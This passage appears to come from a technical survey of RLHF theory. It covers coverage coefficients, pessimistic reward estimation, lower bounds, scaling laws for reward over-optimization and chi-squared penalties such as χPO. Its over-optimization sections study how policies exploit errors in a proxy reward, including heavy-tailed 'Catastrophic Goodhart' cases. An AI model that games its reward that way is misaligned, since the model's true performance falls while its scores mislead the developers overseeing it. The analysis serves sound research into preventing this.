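A lower reward error helps, but how low it must be depends on the data. At $\epsilon=0.05$, no learned reward could put D above A in this example. If D's share were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the same error would again allow D to rank above A. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. A low enough expected error guarantees low regret (suboptimality), but for any fixed level of error there are data distributions that allow high regret. A test-set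 error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the policy will move from the test data.

### Coverage in feature space

A response that never appears in the data has an infinite density ratio, but its reward may still be predictable. Suppose the reward is linear in correctness and length. If labelers compare short correct answers with both short wrong ones and long correct ones, their labels also determine the reward of a long wrong answer.

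Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses over all prompts, and let $v$ be a fixed reference vector. The feature coverage coefficient is

$$\Lambda_\pi=\|\bar\phi_\pi-v\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}=\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of feature differences from the previous section. If the estimated weights are wrong by $\Delta$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

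$$|\Delta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)|\ \le\ \|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\Lambda_\pi.$$

The estimation lemma bounds the error on the data, $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$, and $\Lambda_\pi$ converts it into an error for the policy. Jiang and Xie point out that this requires the data to cover only the direction of the policy's average feature vector, not every direction in which its individual responses vary.

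When each response has its own feature and $v$ is the reference policy's average feature vector, $\Lambda_\pi$ equals $\sqrt{(C^\pi-1)/2}$ for large samples with $\lambda=0$, so the two definitions agree. With fewer features than responses, feature coverage can be far better, but only under the assumption that rewards extrapolate linearly. If that assumption is false, $\Lambda_\pi$ can be small even when the data contain no information about the policy's reward.

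### Four actions for which the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem in which the greedy policy fails even though the data cover the best policy well. The problem has one prompt and four responses, or actions, each with three features. The true weights are $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and the third feature is zero for every response.

Labelers compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons. These two differ only in the second feature, so the labels give information only about $\theta_2$. The remaining comparison is between $a_2$ and $a_3$, which differ only in the first feature, so only this label gives information about $\theta_1$. The true reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower than that of $a_3$, but the labeler prefers $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. When that happens, maximum likelihood raises $\hat\theta_1$ until the length of $\hat\theta$ reaches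 its limit, which is 2 here. For large $n$ this gives $\hat\theta_1\approx1.36$.

The table shows a typical result for $n=10{,}000$ when the single label is wrong. The penalty belongs to the pessimistic algorithm described below.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Learned reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.00 | −3.54 |
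| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 5.00 | −3.64 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best action is $a_4$. But $a_1$ outscores $a_4$ by $\hat\theta_1$, and $a_2$ outscores $a_3$ by the same amount. So whenever $\hat\theta_1$ is positive, whatever $\hat\theta_2$ is, the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. Yet the reward model fits its own data closely, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.03 on the compared pairs.

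The theorem states that the expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The published proof covers only $n>500$ because it also requires an accurate $\hat\theta_2$. The argument above does not require this, and it fails only when the labels on $a_1$ and $a_2$ are so one-sided that the length limit pushes $\hat\theta_1$ to zero or below. This has probability at most about 2%, so the expected suboptimality is at least 0.26 for every $n$ above 1.

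The example is artificial because the number of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$ stays at one as $n$ grows. If pairs were drawn at random from a fixed distribution that included this pair, its count would grow with $n$, and the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly. The theorem shows that good coverage of the best policy does not guarantee a good greedy policy, but it does not rule out that more data would help a particular project. Still, there are so many possible responses that any preference dataset leaves some with one label or none.

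### Pessimism: choosing by the worst plausible reward

Pessimism means choosing a policy by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, the pessimistic maximum-likelihood estimator:

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood. Form a confidence set of every $\theta$ within the length limit that satisfies $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le f$, where the radius $f$ is the error bound from the estimation lemma. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true weights.
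2. For each policy, find the weights in the set that give it the lowest value. If we ignore the length limit, this value is $\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\Lambda_\pi$, the learned value minus a penalty for poor coverage.
3. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the table, $v=0$ and $f=5/\sqrt n=0.05$. The penalty on $a_1$ and $a_2$ is about 5 and does not shrink as $n$ grows, because there is still only one label about $\theta_1$. The penalty on $a_4$ does shrink, and the algorithm picks $a_4$.

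The guarantee follows from the same decomposition as before, with the lowest plausible value in place of the learned one. If the true weights are in the confidence set, no policy's lowest plausible value can exceed its true value, so the overestimate of $\hat\pi$ is zero or negative. This leaves only the underestimate of $\pi^\circ$. The true weights and the worst plausible weights are each within $f$ of $\hat\theta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

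$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2f\,\Lambda_{\pi^\circ}=2C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\Lambda_{\pi^\circ}.$$

The bound no longer depends on how well the data cover the learned policy, so the data only need to cover the comparison policy (single-policy coverage). The bound also holds for every comparison policy at once. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the algorithm can still compete with a slightly worse policy that the data cover well.

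The radius of 0.05 is much smaller than the lemma's radius, which is about 7 at $n=10{,}000$ with $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. With the lemma's radius, the algorithm would still avoid $a_1$ and $a_2$, but it would choose $a_3$ over $a_4$ until $n$ reached about 50 million. The loss would be only 0.1, but this shows how conservative the procedure becomes with worst-case constants.

The penalty also applies to the feature vector averaged over all prompts. Errors on different prompts can therefore cancel, which keeps the penalty small. But the best response to one prompt then depends on the responses chosen for the others, so the policy cannot be optimized one prompt at a time.

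### Why the algorithm subtracts a reference vector

Suppose a prompt has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so it cancels from every comparison and its weight can't be learned from the labels. With $v=0$, the coverage coefficient of the response (1, 1) therefore grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, even if labelers compare the two responses a million times. With $v=(1,0)$, the coefficient is at most 1, because it then depends only on the difference between the responses, which the data cover well. That difference is enough to choose between them.

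Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data, and remark that subtracting a constant vector does not change the resulting policy. This is true of the greedy policy, but the pessimistic policy can change because its penalty depends on $v$. With $v=0$ and a very small $\lambda$, both responses in the example receive almost the same very large penalty, so the choice between them is nearly greedy.

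### No algorithm can avoid the cost of poor coverage

Take all problems in which the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most $\Lambda$, with $v=0$ and an invertible $\Sigma$. Zhu and colleagues prove that for $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least

$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

on some problem in this family, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. This is the lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the first section with its dependence on coverage written out, and the pessimistic upper bound grows with $\Lambda$ in the same way.

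The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each, which we call common, rare and baseline. Most comparisons are between the common response and the baseline, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ involve the rare response. For each prompt, the rare response is either slightly better than the common one or worse by the same amount. An algorithm that cannot tell which of these two responses is better will choose the wrong one on a substantial share of prompts.

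For example, with $\Lambda=10$ and 1,000 comparisons per prompt, the rare response gets 20 labels. Its estimated reward then has a standard error of about 0.45, which is too large to tell reliably whether the response is 0.2 better or 0.2 worse than the common one. Doubling $\Lambda$ divides the number of useful labels by four, so the same accuracy requires four times as many comparisons.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves another lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension. It applies to every method, including DPO, that learns only from comparisons of responses sampled from the starting model. If the responses came from a different language model, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead.

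### General reward functions and decisions over several steps

Zhan and colleagues extend pessimism to any bounded class of reward functions that contains the true one. Their confidence set contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum, so they don't need features or a covariance matrix to define it. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses, which serves the same purpose as $v$.

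Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, of the error in the comparison policy's advantage to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The coefficient is zero if the comparison policy is the reference distribution. They therefore recommend using the distribution that generated one of the two responses in each compared pair as the reference, so that the learned policy is at least as good as the source of the data with probability at least $1-\delta$.

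Zhan and colleagues also study problems with several steps, in which labelers compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Small differences at each step can then multiply. If each of a response's 100 tokens is 1.1 times as likely under the policy as in the data, the density ratio is 1.1 at every step but about 13,800 for the whole response. They prove that per-step coverage is not enough in general. On some problems, the suboptimality stays above a positive constant no matter how many comparisons there are, even when the reward is a sum over steps.

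*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) uses a different kind of feedback, the actions a person takes at each step. It assumes that the person chooses actions with higher long-term value more often, with probabilities that have the same exponential form as in the Plackett-Luce model. The method estimates those values by maximum likelihood, recovers the reward by regression, and then plans backward from the last step, subtracting a coverage penalty at each step.

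With single-policy coverage, the suboptimality falls as $1/\sqrt n$, as it does when rewards are observed directly. However, the bound contains a factor of $e^H$ for $H$ steps, which is about 22,000 when $H=10$. This factor arises for the same reason as the exponential factor in the estimation lemma, since values can range up to $H$. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

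### Can anyone compute the confidence set?

For a neural network, the confidence set would contain every setting of billions of weights that fits the labels almost as well as the best one. Finding the worst of these settings for each candidate policy, and then the policy with the best worst case, is a nested optimization problem that nobody can solve exactly at this scale. Zhu and colleagues say that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly implementable with a neural network. Zhan and colleagues call the planning step in their own pessimistic algorithm computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a penalty term, which is feasible but departs from the exact procedure that their theorem covers.

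The KL penalty used in practical training is usually said to address this problem. It keeps the policy near the reference policy, and so near the data if the compared responses came from that policy. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a theoretical rationale for such penalties. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide single-policy guarantees, and they propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead.

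Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, question whether pessimism is needed at all if the KL penalty is part of the objective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward keeps $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. No candidate policy can then move entirely onto a rare response, so data that cover the reference policy cover all of them to some degree. For a finite class of $N$ reward functions, the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward is enough, and the number of comparisons that suffices is

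$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;C_{\text{ref}}\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and $\epsilon$ is now the allowed shortfall in the KL-regularized objective. This does not contradict the four-action example, where the policy has no KL penalty and the ratio has no limit.

The guarantee weakens sharply as $\beta$ shrinks. The factor in front of $C_{\text{ref}}$ is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ is dangerous in the example of the four presidential answers too. With the faulty reward model that scores D at 1.2 and A at 1, the KL-regularized policy answers D 0.2% of the time at $\beta=1$, 1.5% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.02$.

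## How the true reward changes with optimization and the amount of data

In that example, lowering $\beta$ first raises the policy's true reward, then reduces it. The true reward rises from 0.20 under the reference policy to 0.74 at $\beta=1$ and 0.97 at $\beta=0.1$, because the policy gives the right name more often. At $\beta=0.02$ it drops to −0.96. The learned reward rises throughout, to about 1.2. A fall in true reward while the learned reward keeps rising is called over-optimization.

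### Measuring the rise and fall

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this pattern with human labelers. The paper trained models to summarize Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared the models' summaries with reference summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with their preferences.

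Measuring precisely how the true reward changes with optimization takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

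One of their two optimization methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If no two responses tie, a response at quantile $u$ of the scores becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this formula is only an upper bound in general. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the bound is already loose at about 20 samples for a prompt whose responses vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?"

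The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty, because a penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the reference policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

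$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

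Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gold score, so a safe KL budget for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but $a$ and $b$ did not vary with the amount of data according to a simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

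Other researchers have since found similar curves in different kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found them for DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which a model trained on rubric scores for medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240, after which the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still found a little over-optimization after four rounds of fresh labels.

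### When errors in the score cause a fall

An imperfect reward model does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a score that is too high by the same constant for every response. Random error need not cause a fall either. Suppose that the true reward and the score are jointly normal under the reference policy, with correlation $\rho$, and that the true reward has standard deviation $\sigma$. Weighting responses by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ then raises both averages in a fixed proportion, and the gain in true reward at a KL divergence of $K$ is

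$$\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

If half of the score's variance is independent noise, $\rho\approx0.71$. The policy then gets about 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give, but more optimization always increases the true reward.

Gao and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that this kind of noise can't explain their falling curves. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

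Rare, very large errors are another possible cause. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score equal to the true reward plus an error. If the two are independent, both have light tails and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty useless. Suppose one in a million of the original model's responses has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time can raise its average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original model, and its true reward need not improve. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the two open reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward.

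Errors in scoring the best responses harm the true reward most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares artificial scores that have errors on different responses. If the score reverses the order of the best responses, the policy looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapses at a large one. If the score ranks only the top 10% correctly, the policy soon comes close to the optimal curve. For best-of-$n$ and a related method, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction exactly once.

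### A joint limit from comparisons and KL divergence

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a simple model to derive a limit on how much a policy can improve with a given number of comparisons, which none of the preceding results provides.

Each possible response $i$ has a true reward $R_i$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to the prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others. Labelers compare $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy picks a relevant response without using information about rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The learned policy can depend on all the labels and may differ from the reference policy by at most $K$ nats on average. Its gain, $\Delta$, is its average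 true reward minus $\mu$.

**The KL limit.** The first section showed that, for any reward, a policy's expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence is at most $\beta\log Z$. Apply this to the reward's excess over $\mu$, and to the joint distribution of rewards, labels, prompt and chosen response. The two policies differ only in how they choose the response, so the KL divergence between the joint distributions is at most $K$. The reference policy's choice has a normally distributed reward, which gives $\beta\log Z=\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Therefore

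$$\Delta\ \le\ \beta K+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\qquad\text{for every }\beta>0.$$

The right side is smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

This half was already known. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ during training and suggests this might be an upper bound. Mroueh proved the bound for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

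**The data limit.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives an average reward of $\mu$. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $W$, the excess reward of the best response that is both relevant and in the data, or zero if that is higher. On average, at most $2pM$ responses are both relevant and in the data. For any $t>0$, the average of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ for a single response is $g=e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at least 1. An exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

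$$\mathbb E\big[e^{tW}\big]\ \le\ 1+2pM\,g\ \le\ (1+2pM)\,g.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb E[W]\le\log\mathbb E\,e^{tW}$. Taking logs and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\ \le\ \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ makes the right side $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Together, the two limits are

$$\Delta\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about how developers fit the reward or train the policy, and it holds with or without noise in the labels.

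**The matching construction.** Take $m=\lfloor\sqrt{2M}\rfloor$ responses and compare every pair once, which needs at most $M$ comparisons. Without label noise, this reveals their full ranking. The policy then draws up to $e^K$ of the relevant ones at random and returns the best of them. Picking the best of $s$ randomly drawn responses costs at most $\log s$ nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large $K$ and $p\sqrt{2M}$, its gain approaches

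$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

When $p$ is fixed, this is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, because $\log\sqrt{2M}$ is half of $\log 2M$. With Bradley-Terry noise, the construction ranks responses by their share of wins, and the loss from ranking errors goes to zero as $m$ grows.

The table shows the case $p=1$ with a KL budget too large to matter.

| Comparisons $M$ | Upper bound on the gain | KL budget at which the two limits meet | Responses ranked by the construction | Its gain without label noise |
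|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 7.1 nats | 34 | 2.1σ |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 nats | 141 | 2.6σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 13.3 nats | 774 | 3.2σ |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper bound by only 37%. Doubling it would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow like $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. However, their model doesn't produce a fall in true reward. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected reward given the labels, so a policy's average score always equals its average true reward. True reward therefore levels off once the budget exceeds the data limit. The falls in the experiments come from proxies with errors that this ideal proxy doesn't have.

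### Why the growth is so slow

In the linear model from earlier sections, the error in the estimated reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. This is consistent with a gain that grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$ because the two models make opposite assumptions about what can be learned from a comparison. With linear rewards, every label gives information about the same $d$ weights, which determine the reward of every response, including those nobody has compared. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the rewards are independent, so learning about one response can help with another only if comparisons link them. More data helps only by adding candidates to choose from, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

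For example, suppose the reward depends on 100 independent, normally distributed features and has a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 Bradley-Terry comparisons of random pairs, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is about 0.99. The policy then gains about 99% of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for any $K$. With independent rewards and the same number of comparisons, the gain can't exceed $4.45\sigma$, however large $K$ is.

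Also, one rate describes an error that falls toward zero, while the other describes a gain over the reference policy, which keeps growing because normally distributed rewards have no maximum.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a larger version of Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 training prompts, they split 600 responses into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

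They optimized by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting the 8,192 responses by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, an idealized form of KL-regularized training. For each proxy they took the highest average gold score across optimization strengths, then fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ to the results for ten dataset sizes.

Without label noise, the fits had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.97 and 0.99. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-$n$, $R^2$ was only 0.80 for $\sqrt M$ and 0.57 for $M$, so growth was clearly much slower than either. But $R^2$ was 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$. These two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, curves of these shapes with the same endpoints differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. On the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favor $\sqrt{\log M}$ when labels had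 no noise.

With Bradley-Terry noise, which changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the smallest proxy about equally well (0.954 and 0.951 for best-of-$n$). The experiment is therefore good evidence that growth is roughly logarithmic, but weak evidence for the square root.

It is also weak evidence for the explanation. If rewards were independent, using each response in only one pair would be a poor design, because the winner of a pair is on average only $0.56\sigma$ above the mean and further pairs would not raise that figure. The test responses also answered new prompts, so the gains must have come from what the proxies learned about other responses. The model represents this transfer only through $p$, the chance that a response in the data is also relevant to a new prompt. The gold scores were also not normally distributed on the four prompts whose distributions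 Aouad and colleagues examined. The law may describe these experiments well for reasons other than those in its proof.

The datasets grew by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The curve could be different if more labels were collected on a fixed set of prompts. The fits also use the height of the peak and not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't test the recommended budget of $\log(pM)$. Finding the peak requires the gold score, which developers don't have when the preferences come from people.

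Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and actual policy training to future work. Policy training could change the results considerably. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) computes the largest possible gain in a reward model's score at each KL divergence $K$, which is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for normally distributed rewards. On summarization and safety tasks, best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, but policies trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm) fell well below it at every KL divergence tested. A trained policy may therefore need a much larger KL budget than the law predicts to make full use of its comparisons.

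For human labels, the available evidence covers the accuracy of reward models, not the reward after optimization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, accuracy also grew logarithmically, rising by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The loss fell as a power of the number of comparisons on tests of spotting flawed answers, but showed no clear trend on tests of subjective preference.

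## Penalties that keep a policy within the data

A KL penalty works as pessimism only if it is large whenever the reward model could be badly wrong about the policy. The table shows an example with two possible responses to a prompt, where the policy gives the rarer one with probability 0.1 and the reference policy's probability of giving it varies. The reward model's root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ on pairs from the reference policy and $\beta$ are both 0.1.

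| Reference probability of the rare response | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest error in advantage | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 nats | 10.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 nats | about 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.11 | 500 |

Making the response a thousand times rarer multiplies the possible error by 32, but the KL penalty does not even triple. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it barely registers a very large ratio. (An error of 7.1 requires a reward model that overrates the rare response by about 70 points, so a limit on the scores would reduce it.)

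The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi)=\frac12\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

The earlier bound on the error in a policy's advantage therefore equals $\epsilon\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}(\pi)}$. A chi-squared penalty penalizes the same quantity that limits the reward model's error, and Huang and colleagues base their method on this.

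### When the scores have heavy tails

The previous section gave an example in which rare, enormous errors make a KL penalty useless. The exact condition for this concerns the tail of the scores. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}e^{st}\,\bar F(t)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0,$$

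which means that the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy within the budget has an average score above $M$. If the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the budget shrinks to zero. These results do not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

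The proof raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about $-\frac ct\log\bar F(t)$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows if the tail is heavy. Suppose $c=10$ and $t=1{,}000$. If $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, the divergence is 0.15 nats, and raising $t$ to a million reduces it to 0.0003. For the light tail $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10 nats at both values of $t$.

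A chi-squared penalty does better here. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average score by at most $s\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy. The $t^{-3}$ tail has a finite standard deviation, so a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain. With a tail such as $t^{-1.5}$, the standard deviation is infinite, and the same construction also works against the chi-squared penalty.

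The theorem shows that bad policies exist within any limit on the KL divergence, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training. They also searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrates. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of score for 13 nats of KL divergence, so it would be a poor way to exploit the model. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Bounding the scores rules out the failure, but a bound distorts the objective if the true reward has heavy tails, as profits from trading do.

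### Changing one function in the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), keeps the form of DPO and replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

To see where this comes from, subtract $\beta$ times both the chi-squared and the KL divergence from the expected reward. For each prompt, the combined penalty is $\beta$ times the average over the reference policy of $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective, so the reward minus $\beta f'(z)$ must be the same for every response. Since $f'(z)=(z-1)+(\log z+1)=\phi(z)$, this gives

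$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\text{a constant that depends only on }x.$$

The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO. With $z_{w,i}$ and $z_{l,i}$ for the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}(\pi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_{w,i})-\beta\,\phi(z_{l,i})\big]\Big),$$

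where the clip limits the difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$, and the true reward lies between 0 and $R$.

The KL term contributes little to pessimism, but the derivation needs it. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability positive because the slope of $z\log z$ goes to minus infinity as $z$ approaches zero. Huang and colleagues show that any KL weight above 0 and up to 1 gives the same guarantee.

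The density ratio of the optimal policy can approach $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, but stays below $1+R/\beta$ under the combined penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In the earlier example with four presidential answers and a faulty reward model, the KL-regularized policy gave the invented biography 98% of the time at $\beta=0.02$. The combined penalty reduces this to 1% and raises the true reward from −0.96 to 0.98. However, a KL penalty alone achieves a true reward of 0.99 at $\beta=0.2$. The main advantage of the combined penalty here is that a badly chosen $\beta$ does less damage, but even with the combined penalty, the policy gives the biography about 20% of the time if $\beta$ is as low as 0.001.

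### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues' main theorem assumes the following:

- Both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The true reward lies between 0 and $R$, with $R\ge1$.
- The class of policies $\Pi$ over which training searches contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined penalty (realizability).
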